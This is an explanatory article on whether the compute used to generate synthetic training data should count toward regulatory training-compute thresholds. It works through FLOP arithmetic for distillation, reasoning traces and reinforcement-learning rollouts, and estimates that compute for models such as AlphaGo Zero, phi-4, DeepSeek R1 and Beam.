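# Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward training-compute thresholds

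## Training compute and data made by models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023 governments have used it to decide which models need closer supervision. Developers whose models pass a set number of operations take on extra duties. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the NVIDIA A100, a common AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. An A100 running at full speed for one week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

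For most of the history of language models, people wrote the training text, so a count of training operations covered nearly all the compute used to make a model. Developers now also train models on data generated by other models or by the model itself, and generating that data takes compute. Whether this compute should count toward the model's total is disputed, and including it can put a model over a legal threshold.

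### Running a model and training it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers of matrices. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model processes a sequence of tokens layer by layer and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses this standard accounting. Writing a token takes the same amount of compute as reading one, because every token in the prompt and the answer goes through the layers once.

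Training starts with the same forward pass. The training program then computes an error by comparing the model's probabilities with the actual next token. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would change that error (the gradient). This takes two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient for the layer's own weights, and the other carries the error back to the preceding layer. Each takes about as much compute as the forward pass did, so the backward pass takes 4N per token and the whole training step takes 6N. The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* derives this figure matrix by matrix, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) arrives at the same figure.

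Finally, the program updates the weights, shifting each one slightly to reduce the error. This step adds little to the total compute because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, developers usually add up the gradients from many passes and update the weights once for the whole batch.

The usual estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The result is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. The formula omits part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the standard design for language models)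 relates the tokens of a text to one another. That part grows with the length of the text. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, it exceeds the rest of the computation only when the text is longer than eight times the model's internal width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. The approximation is therefore safe for ordinary documents, but less so for the very long outputs of some reasoning models and agents.

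Both rules describe a dense transformer, which uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. N must then count only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token takes about as much compute per token to run or train as a dense model with 40 billion parameters.

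### Why regulators count operations

The appeal of training compute is mostly practical. Developers can estimate it before training begins, because they already have to plan the model's size, data and chips, and they can calculate it before release. Outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Heim and Koessler add that compute rises with cost, so a rule based on it applies to companies with large budgets and not to small ones.

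Using more training compute with the same method generally produces a more capable model. But Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and Erben and colleagues think the link between compute and capability has weakened. Tests of a model's abilities would be a better guide, but nobody can run them before the model exists, so Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as a first filter, followed by the tests.

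A training-compute threshold is an amount of compute above which duties apply, such as notifying an authority or evaluating the model for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap is an amount that a model may not exceed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares existing regimes, all of which trigger duties rather than setting caps.

A counting method can be good enough for a threshold but too loose for a cap. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer must write some reports and run some tests, and the regulator can relax the requirements afterwards. Heim and Koessler ask that precautions based on compute alone be removable once they prove unnecessary. Under a cap, the count determines whether the developer may make the model. Any operation the definition leaves out lets developers do more training within the cap, and they have a much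 stronger reason to shift work into uncounted operations than they do under a threshold.

### Teachers, students and generated data

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a capable teacher produces targets for a smaller student. With human text, the target at each position is the one token that the author wrote. A teacher can instead supply a probability for every possible token, so the student also learns how plausible the alternatives were. The teacher can also write text, which the student trains on as it would on human text. Some writers use "distillation" only for training on probabilities, but here it covers both methods.

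Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind, cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, as an example of how large the gains can be. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and its training took 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Looking only at the student's own training would give a poor idea of where its abilities came from.

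A teacher can be the same size as its student or smaller. An earlier version of a model can teach a later one, and a model can train on its own successful attempts. The data produced in these ways is called synthetic data, and the dispute over counting the compute used to generate it is mainly about reasoning traces, the results of searches, and agent rollouts.

A reasoning trace is a written chain of steps from a question to an answer. For example, a school mathematics dataset might include a problem about two pumps filling a tank, with the answer "40 minutes" and no working. A model can write out the working, and the student model then trains on the steps as well as the answer. The trace may be many times longer than the original answer, and generating each token takes a forward pass. Epoch AI mentions expanding basic problems into individual steps as a use of models that current ways of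 counting compute may miss.

Search generates training data by trying many candidates and recording the results. AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017, trained entirely on games against itself. For each position, its neural network proposed moves, and a search algorithm explored the positions that might follow and recommended a better move. Training adjusted the network to match the recommendation more closely, so the next search started with a stronger network. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and training on that move about 10¹¹, so the program used some 500 times as much compute to find each move as to learn from it. The equivalent for a language model is to sample many answers to one question and train on those that a checker accepts.

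An agent rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a model that can take actions, including the responses of its environment. In a typical software repair, the model opens files, changes some lines and runs the tests. If the tests fail, it reads the error message and tries something else until they pass or it runs out of steps. The developer can train on the successful attempts, or use success and failure as a reward signal. The model uses compute to process what the environment returns as well as to generate its own output. The environment may also be synthetic. Epoch AI reports that models generated entire practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking criteria, for Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

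### The three costs of a synthetic example

Each synthetic example involves three separate uses of compute: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce the example, and training the student on it. Human-written data involves only the last, because a human author's work takes no FLOP (leaving aside any models that the developer uses to filter or rewrite the data).

In a hypothetical case, a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student model with 40 billion parameters. Both models are dense, and the student trains on each token once.

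| Expense | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Running the teacher | 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the student | 6 × 40 billion × 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

Counting only the student's own training gives a total of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Adding the compute used to run the teacher raises the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, and adding the teacher's training as well raises it to 4.64 × 10²⁵. The student's weights and abilities are the same in all three cases.

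Busbridge and colleagues treat this choice as an engineering problem. Their formula for the compute used in distillation always includes training the student, and it can separately include or exclude running the teacher and training it. Developers who already own the teacher, or plan to offer it to customers anyway, can exclude its training. Those who store the teacher's outputs and reuse them for enough students can treat the compute used to run it as negligible. When the budget includes the teacher's training and there is only one student, ordinary training always produces a better model than distillation for the same total compute. When the budget excludes the teacher's compute, distillation produces a better model up to a certain budget.

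They also worked out how a developer should divide a compute budget that covers training the teacher, running it and training the student. For students above roughly 10 billion parameters and budgets above roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, the best division was about equal among the three, so counting only the student's training would miss about two thirds of the compute. This result is an extrapolation, because their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and their longest runs used 512 billion tokens, so no single run used more than about 4 × 10²² FLOP. It also covers only teachers that supply probabilities, without search or discarded attempts.

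An engineer sets those switches according to whose compute is being used. A regulator wants a number that indicates how capable the student may be, and so needs a different basis for deciding which of the three kinds of compute to count. The narrowest count includes only update compute, the forward and backward passes that change the student's weights. A wider count adds generation compute, the operations used to run models to make the training data. The widest also includes embodied compute, which was used to train the teachers. When a model generates its own data, as AlphaGo Zero did, the teacher's training is already part of the student's, so only the generation compute is in question.

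Generation compute is easy to confuse with the compute that a model uses after release, because the operations are identical. A forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token whether the output goes to a customer or into a training set. Output that goes into a training set can change a model's weights, and every copy of that model keeps the change. Running a model for users can also raise its performance, such as when it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times, and Ansari argues that rules based on training compute don't account for this at all. That argument concerns the regulation of use, and a regulator could accept or reject it without deciding how to count the compute used to generate training data.

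Some activities serve both training and deployment. A company may use the same chips to run one teacher model for customers and to generate data for its next student model. Only the compute used for the student's data might then count toward the student's total. A company may also save customer conversations and train on them months later. It ran those forward passes to serve customers, so making the data took no extra compute. Erben and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as training and deployment increasingly overlap.

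## The arithmetic of generating data and training on it

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the teacher, and training on it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter of the student. For a whole dataset, the ratio of generation compute to training compute also depends on how much of the generated text the developer discards and how many times the student trains on the rest.

### The ratio for a teacher and a student

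Suppose that a teacher with T parameters generates G tokens. The developer filters the output and keeps a fraction A, the acceptance rate. A student with S parameters then trains on the kept tokens for E epochs, or complete passes through the data. Generation takes 2 × T × G FLOP, and the weight updates take 6 × S × A × G × E. Dividing one by the other removes G:

generation compute ÷ update compute = (T ÷ S) ÷ (3 × A × E)

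If the developer keeps every token and the student trains on each one once, A and E are both 1, and the ratio is one third of T ÷ S. Generation then takes more compute than training if the teacher is more than three times the student's size. Discarding half of the tokens doubles the ratio, and a second epoch halves it. For a mixture-of-experts model, T or S is the number of active parameters. The distillation formula of Busbridge and colleagues gives the same ratio with A and E equal to 1, because the developer discards nothing.

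The acceptance rate is a share of tokens, which can differ from the share of answers. If a developer keeps half of the answers but the rejected ones are three times as long, the acceptance rate is only 25 per cent. The rate can be very low for hard problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses rejection sampling to obtain correct solutions to problems that the original model almost never solves. In rejection sampling, the model makes many attempts and the developer keeps only the successes. If each success takes 50 attempts of similar length, generation takes 50 times as much compute as generating the kept text alone.

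### An invented example

This example, also invented, uses the same two dense models as the earlier one: a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a student with 40 billion parameters. The teacher again generates 10 trillion tokens, but the developer now keeps only 1 trillion of them. The student trains once on those and on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text.

| Compute included | Calculation | FLOP added | Running total |
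|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 40 billion × 16 trillion | 3.84 × 10²⁴ | 3.84 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the kept tokens | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 4.64 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the discarded tokens | 2 × 400 billion × 9 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.18 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.78 × 10²⁵ |

Only the last two totals exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting discarded samples would put this student over the threshold, while counting only the kept ones would leave it at less than half. Synthetic text makes up 6 per cent of the student's training tokens, but generating it accounts for 68 per cent of the 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating the synthetic text takes 33 times as much compute as training on it (10 ÷ 0.3).

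A small change in the filter can move the model across the threshold. If the developer kept one token in seven, the teacher would need to generate only 7 trillion tokens, and the total for all the generation and the student's training would be 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer kept one in eight, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The teacher's design has a larger effect. If the teacher were a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, training and running it would take a tenth of the compute. The total would then be 8.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP even with the teacher's training included, so the student would stay under the threshold whichever way the regulator counted.

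### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model generates the attempts itself, so T and S are equal, and generation's share of total compute is 1 ÷ (1 + 3 × A × E), where A is the acceptance rate and E is the number of updates per token.

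| Rollout tokens used for training | Generation share, one update per token | Generation share, four updates per token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 8% |
| One in two | 40% | 14% |
| One in three | 50% | 20% |
| One in ten | 77% | 45% |

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 FLOP, or 25 per cent. If the developer uses only one token in ten, the model spends 20 FLOP per parameter on generation for every 6 on training, and generation accounts for 20 of every 26 FLOP, or about 77 per cent.

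Developers have several reasons to discard rollouts. Many methods sample a group of answers to the same question and compare each answer's score with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from, and the developer may drop the whole group. A developer may also run the model just to find out how it does on each question. *sGPO* (2026) includes such a profiling pass, which samples eight answers to every question without updating the weights. The method generates more answers so that it can train on less, because generating a token takes less compute than training on one.

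### What the formulas leave out

The formulas include one forward pass per generated token and one training step per kept token. Like the 6ND estimate, they omit part of the computation for attention. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that run and train language models, adds this part as 4 times the product of layers, attention width and context length for each generated token, and 12 times that product for each training token. In a 40-billion-parameter model with 60 layers and an attention width of 8,000, a context of 10,000 tokens would add 1.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to the usual 8 × 10¹⁰ for generating a token.

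Training on a token still takes three times as much compute as generating it, so the shares in reinforcement learning stay the same. But the total, which a regulator compares with the threshold, rises by about a quarter. With a separate teacher, the ratio can also change. Busbridge and colleagues rejected the 2N rule for small models with long contexts and added a correction that shrinks as models grow. Since the 2N rule underestimates a small student's compute by more than a large teacher's, it somewhat overstates the compute used for generation relative to training.

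Prompts also take compute to process, and papers differ on whether to count this as part of generation. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) leaves the prompt out of its estimate for generation but includes it in the one for updates. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) includes the prompt in generation. The difference is small for a short question with a long answer, but it can be large for an agent. Suppose an agent reads 30,000 tokens of files and writes 5,000 tokens, and the developer trains once on the whole rollout. Generation is 25 per cent of the total compute if it includes both the tokens the agent read and those it wrote, and under 5 per cent if it includes only those it wrote.

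The 25 per cent figure assumes that the system stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed. If it loses them between two actions, it has to process the whole history again. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model, describes a system that sends a rollout back to the same processor after each tool use to preserve these results.

Many methods also use a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from an earlier stage. The training program runs it on the same text and penalises the model being trained for moving too far from the reference model's probabilities. *sGPO* counts 2N for generating a token, 2N for the reference model and 6N for the update. Generation is then 20 per cent of the total, compared with 25 per cent without the reference model. Erben and colleagues count 8N per token for a method that trains on stored answers,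 since they include only the reference pass and the update.

Grading models add more forward passes. A reward model scores an answer, while a value model estimates the likely reward at every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* counts about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token each model processes. A value model usually trains alongside the main model, so it needs backward passes too. Developers can reduce this compute by grading selectively. When Reflection AI used a judge model, it applied the model only to rollouts that had already passed automated checks.

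In some methods, scoring takes nearly all the training time. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* trains a small model to suggest concepts that might help a second, frozen model solve a problem. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the frozen model writes 1,024 answers and a judge assesses each one. In a typical 413-second training step, writing the answers took about 300 seconds, judging them 85, and updating the small model 10.

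The ratio formula doesn't apply here because no model trains on the 1,024 answers, which are used only to determine the reward for the suggestions. If generation compute includes only the compute used to produce training text, it excludes the compute used to produce these answers, even though the small model could not learn without them.

The update can also take more than 6N. Storing every intermediate result from a long rollout requires a lot of memory, so some training programs discard the results and recalculate them during the backward pass. This adds roughly another forward pass, for a total of about 8N. Reflection AI used this technique in Beam's reinforcement learning, but its utilisation figures exclude the repeated operations.

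Tool execution adds little to the FLOP count unless the tool is an AI model. Compilers, software tests and web browsers generally run on ordinary processors. But a rollout can stay on an AI chip while it waits for a tool to finish, which uses chip time without adding model operations.

### Why generation takes a larger share of chip time

Generation usually takes a larger share of chip time (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they are in use) than of FLOP, because a model has to finish one token before it can start the next. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory. During training, or when a model reads a prompt, one fetch can be used for thousands of tokens at once. During generation, it is used for only one token from each answer in progress, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

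*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) calculates the effect for a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on NVIDIA H20 chips. An H20 can perform about 74 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, but writing 64 answers at once requires only about 11 operations per byte. Even if the memory runs at 80 per cent of its maximum speed, the chip reaches 12 per cent of its peak FLOP/s. An H100 can perform about 590 operations per byte, so by the same calculation it would reach about 1.5 per cent.

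The mixture-of-experts design contributes to this low figure. Each token uses only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, but the 64 answers together use about 87 per cent of them, so the chip has to fetch most of the weights.

Liu's figures are theoretical. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured utilisation, the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that the model's calculations achieve, on a single H100. Small audio-language models reached 3.3 to 9.95 per cent when generating many outputs at once, and 0.3 per cent or less when generating one at a time.

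Training typically reaches 20 to 60 per cent of the hardware's peak throughput, according to Erben and colleagues. Reflection AI reports 21 per cent for Beam's pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. It reports only 7.7 per cent for a later stage with contexts of 512,000 tokens, but that figure leaves out the arithmetic for attention, which is substantial at such lengths.

Suppose utilisation is 5 per cent in generation and 40 per cent in training. A reinforcement learning run that trains once on every token it generates would then use 25 per cent of its FLOP but 73 per cent of its chip time for generation. This difference wouldn't apply to a teacher that only supplies probabilities for existing text, because it can process many tokens together.

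Measured times are close to this estimate. *RollPacker* (2025) found that in reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model, rollouts took about 70 per cent of the time in each step and training took 21 to 23 per cent. The rollout share was 65 to 72 per cent in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026). This share rises as answers get longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a coding model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 per cent when the limit was 32,000 or more.

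The chips are idle for some of this time. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) examined, 99 per cent of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, but the last took about 123 seconds. Training usually can't start until every answer is finished, so chips that finish early have to wait. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of all GPU time on average in the run it analysed.

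Generating and training at the same time can remove much of the waiting. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) did this in *PipelineRL*, starting new answers as old ones finished. They used 48 chips for generation and 80 to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, so generation occupied less than 40 per cent of the chips. Reflection AI also ran the two at the same time but used between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for every training chip, or roughly 80 to 84 per cent of the total. Its model was much larger and did long tasks with tools, which may explain some of the difference.

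Methods that save chip time can even increase the number of operations. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together in one pass. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* reports that this technique made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. But the main model also performs operations on the wrong guesses, and the draft model adds operations of its own.

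The number of chips assigned to generation is therefore a poor guide to its share of FLOP. If there were 4.5 generating chips for each training chip, and training ran at 20 per cent utilisation, generation would account for 31 per cent of the FLOP at 2 per cent utilisation and 69 per cent at 10 per cent.

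## How much generation recent models have used

Few developers publish how much compute they use to generate training data, so outsiders have to estimate it from model sizes, token counts and chip counts. The estimates vary widely. One program used about 540 times as much compute to generate its data as to train on it, while some datasets took less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the student.

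### Search in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, has the largest ratio. Its neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. Before every move, the program ran a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Without the search, training would only have reinforced the moves the network already rated most probable.

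Each simulation in the search starts from the current position and follows a line of moves. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network once to estimate the winner and updates the record for each move on the line, so the next simulation has better information. The search soon stops exploring a move that looks attractive but loses a few turns later.

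When the search ended, the program recorded how often the simulations had chosen each move. These frequencies became the training target for the network's move probabilities. For every position in a game, the winner of that game became the target for the network's other output.

Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 540 times as much compute to search for a move as to train on it. The number of simulations explains this ratio. The original AlphaGo Zero paper, by Silver and colleagues, reports 1,600 simulations per move, which require roughly 1,600 forward passes. Training on a position takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, which gives a ratio of about 533, close to the estimate. If the network trained once on each position, the updates used about 0.2 per cent of the total compute.

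A developer training a language model on its own output would reach the same ratio only by generating about 1,600 tokens for every token kept.

### Synthetic text for pre-training

Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated the text. Epoch AI doesn't show its calculation, but phi-4's technical report allows a rough reconstruction. The model has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and a quarter of that is 2.1 × 10²³. The technical report gives the size of the synthetic text as about 400 billion tokens. If Microsoft kept all the text that GPT-4o generated, GPT-4o would need about 260 billion active parameters for the estimate to hold.

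OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, the compute used for generation would fall to about 10 per cent of that used for pre-training. If it has 260 billion and half of the generated text was discarded, the figure would rise to 50 per cent.

A teacher with 260 billion active parameters uses about six times as much compute to generate a token as phi-4 uses to train on it once. But phi-4 trained on 25 times as many tokens as GPT-4o generated, counting human text and repeated passes over the synthetic text, so generation comes to only a quarter of pre-training compute. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case because its share of synthetic data was unusually large. Including generation would still raise its total only to about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

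Preference tuning, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, can need very little generation. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. The developers collected answers from several models, had another model grade them, and trained on pairs of better and worse answers. This training used about 150 million tokens and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the original model. If a model of the same size wrote all the answers and the developers kept one token in ten, generation would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.003 per cent of the original model's training compute.

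Some developers publish detailed compute records that leave out generation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 35,100 GPU-hours for continued pre-training, 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 763 for reinforcement learning, which was about 1.4 per cent of the recorded chip time. The list excludes the chip time for running translation models, which presumably produced training text in Indian languages, and gives no way to calculate it. It also excludes tests, retries and discarded runs.

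### Reasoning traces for distilled models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 and six smaller models it had trained on R1's data. According to DeepSeek's report, this dataset had about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples that had passed DeepSeek's checks, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.

R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating one takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The estimates below assume one trace length, either 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, for all 800,000 samples, which overstates the length of the simpler ones. The students are two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. If each was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens, the larger took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the smaller about 1.6 × 10²³.

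| Assumed length and acceptance | FLOP for generation | Relative to pre-training, 32B student | Relative to pre-training, 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, all kept | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.014% | 0.3% |
| 8,000 tokens, one in ten kept | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 0.14% | 3% |
| 32,000 tokens, one in ten kept | 1.9 × 10²² | 0.5% | 12% |

Generation is negligible for the larger student under any of these assumptions. It could be noticeable for the smallest, but only if the traces were long and heavily filtered. DeepSeek also used the same dataset for all six students. Generation is larger relative to the fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student for two passes over 6.4 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is about five times the lowest estimate for generation and about half of the middle one.

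DeepSeek used far more generation to teach a model to reason in the first place. Epoch AI estimates that training R1-Zero, a related model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, took about one-fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. That estimate includes both generating rollouts and updating the model. If generation made up a quarter of that compute, as it does when a model trains once on everything it writes, rollouts alone took about 5 per cent as much compute as pre-training.

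A developer can also collect traces from another company's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Anthropic does not publish the size of those models, but if they had 100 billion active parameters and each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, generation would have taken about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. MiniMax's own chip records would show none of this compute, because it all ran on chips serving Claude.

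### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

Rollouts can require much more generation than a fixed set of traces, because the developer must keep generating new rollouts as the model changes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model, in which volunteers' computers around the world generated the answers and a central cluster updated the weights. At each step the model generated 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 mathematics or coding problems. The cluster divided them into eight batches of 512 and trained on each answer once.

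*INTELLECT-2* reports that inference used about 4.5 times the FLOP of training, and elsewhere gives the ratio as about 4, which would make generation 80 to 82 per cent of the total. This is hard to reconcile with the usual arithmetic. If the model trains once on every token it keeps, a ratio of 4.5 means that the developer discarded about 93 per cent of the tokens it generated.

The run did discard many answers, since the system dropped groups with identical rewards and sampled more until it had a full batch. But the developers had already used a smaller model to remove problems that were too easy or too hard, which should have reduced the waste. The training cluster also did extra forward passes to recalculate intermediate results and answer probabilities, which makes a ratio of 4.5 even harder to reach. The figure may reflect the capacity of the chips on each side rather than the operations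 the models performed, in which case generation's share of the FLOP was lower.

Beam, the open-weight model from Reflection AI, is a more recent and much larger case. Reflection AI pre-trained its 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning then ran for about four weeks on as many as 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for training. If all these chips ran throughout, reinforcement learning took about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million for pre-training.

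The comparison is different when measured in FLOP. Reflection AI reports more than 80 million rollouts in its production jobs. (Its headline figure of over 100 million also includes preliminary runs and a later distillation stage.) The estimate below assumes an average of 50,000 tokens per rollout, or 4 trillion tokens in total, and one training pass on each token.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
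|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 6 × 23.4 billion × 4 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Rollouts, each token processed once | 2 × 23.4 billion × 4 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Rollouts, each token processed five times | 2 × 23.4 billion × 20 trillion | 9.4 × 10²³ |

The last row allows for repeated processing of text in long tasks. After every update, the training system sends new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and unfinished rollouts continue with the new weights. At the next turn, the model has to process the whole history again, because the stored results came from the old weights. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but in one training step out of five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. The model could therefore process the early text of a long rollout many times. The factor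 of five is an assumption, chosen to show the effect of this reprocessing.

Generation would be 25 per cent of the reinforcement-learning compute without this reprocessing and 63 per cent with it. As a rough check, 8,576 chips running at Reflection AI's figure for peak speed could perform 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four weeks. The two estimates of generation compute are 0.4 and 2 per cent of that. The higher one is closer to utilisation measured elsewhere, though longer rollouts or discarded work could also explain the gap.

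Compute spent on discarded work would add to the total. Reflection AI dropped rollouts that ran past a deadline and kept a group of rollouts only when enough of them had finished. It had also filtered several million candidate tasks down to nearly one million, partly by difficulty, which takes trial attempts to measure.

After reinforcement learning, Reflection AI merged two specialised versions of Beam into one by on-policy distillation. The student generated the rollouts, and the teachers supplied probabilities for every possible next token. If the models are the same size, the teacher's pass adds as much compute as a reference model does, so generating the rollouts takes 20 per cent of the total compute. The share rises to 40 per cent if the teacher's pass also counts as generation.

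Smaller experiments show how much the division depends on the task. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software. Rollouts took 81.8 per cent of the running time, even though they had four times as many chips as training. If the two stages took turns, rollouts used about 95 per cent of the active chip time. *RLPE* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for other models. Of its five chips, two handled training, one generated the rollouts and two ran a model that graded them.

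### Whether generation is growing relative to updates

*INTELLECT-2* predicts that inference will take a growing share of the compute in reinforcement learning. As models attempt harder problems, fewer attempts succeed, and more compute goes into finding the few worth training on. The argument is sound within its limits, but the project had an interest in this outcome, since volunteers' computers can generate answers far more easily than they can share the work of updating a large model.

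The published figures don't show a clear trend.

| Run | Measure | Generation relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL, 2025 | Chips | 0.6 |
| *INTELLECT-2*, 2025 | FLOP, as reported | 4 to 4.5 |
| *PEARL*, 2026 | Active chip time, estimated | 18 |
| *RLPE*, 2026 | Chips, without graders | 0.5 |
| Beam, Reflection AI, 2026 | Chips | 3.9 to 5.4 |

The largest model is more than fifty times the size of the smallest, and the tasks range from mathematics problems to software repair, so the differences in ratio may have little to do with the dates. Only *INTELLECT-2* gives its ratio in FLOP.

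Some newer methods also increase the compute for updates. According to *psRL* (2026), agent training no longer fits the assumption that rollouts are the main bottleneck. Earlier methods treated a whole rollout as one training example, but many newer ones split it into steps and train on each step together with everything before it, or let the model branch into several continuations from the same point.

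Suppose an agent completes ten steps of 1,000 tokens each, and each step becomes a training example that repeats all the earlier steps. The agent generates 10,000 tokens, but the examples range from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens long and total 55,000. Training then processes 5.5 times as many tokens as generation, and generation's share of the FLOP falls from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent. *psRL* proposes sharing the repeated text between examples during training, which would remove most of this extra work. Generation's share could therefore be very different for the same rollouts, depending on how the trainer handles them.

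Harder problems, discarded attempts and reprocessed histories increase generation's share of compute, while step-by-step examples and repeated updates reduce it. The share could plausibly be rising steadily within reinforcement learning, but the evidence is too mixed to establish this.

### The growth of post-training

Generation can still become a larger part of a model's total compute if reinforcement learning grows. If reinforcement learning takes one-fifth as much compute as pre-training and a quarter of it is generation, that generation is about 4 per cent of the combined total. If the two stages take equal amounts, the share rises to 12.5 per cent. If they take equal amounts and generation is 80 per cent of reinforcement learning compute, the share is 40 per cent.

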